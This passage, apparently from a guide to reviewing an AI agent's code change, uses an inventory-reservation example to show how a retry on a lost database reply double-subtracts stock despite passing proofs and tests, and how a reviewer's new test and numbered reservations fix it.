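| Dafny proof | Every permitted stock and quantity, in the Dafny version | Whether the contract is right and the Python version agrees with it |
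| Evidence file | The recorded inputs haven't changed | Whether the refusal message really is clear |

The reviewer has little reason to study the arithmetic in `reserve`, because several checks cover it and the stock team has already approved the contract. The database command needs closer review, because the tests, the model and the proof all assume that the database responds, and the retry exists for the case where it doesn't.

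If someone orders three of ten cups and the database's reply gets lost, the retry subtracts three again, and the recorded stock falls to four instead of seven. The change therefore breaks R1, which requires the stock to fall by the quantity ordered, even though every check of R1 passed.

The reviewer sends the change back with a new acceptance test that discards the database's first reply and checks that the stock is seven. The agent changes the code to number each reservation, and the database saves the number in the same step as the subtraction so that it can recognise a repeat. The new and old tests all pass.

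The reviewer then reads the lines that send, number and retry the command, because no proof covers them. The only question left is how long the program should keep trying before it tells the customer it can't confirm the order. The warehouse manager chooses ten seconds, the agent adds the limit and a test for it, and the reviewer accepts the change.
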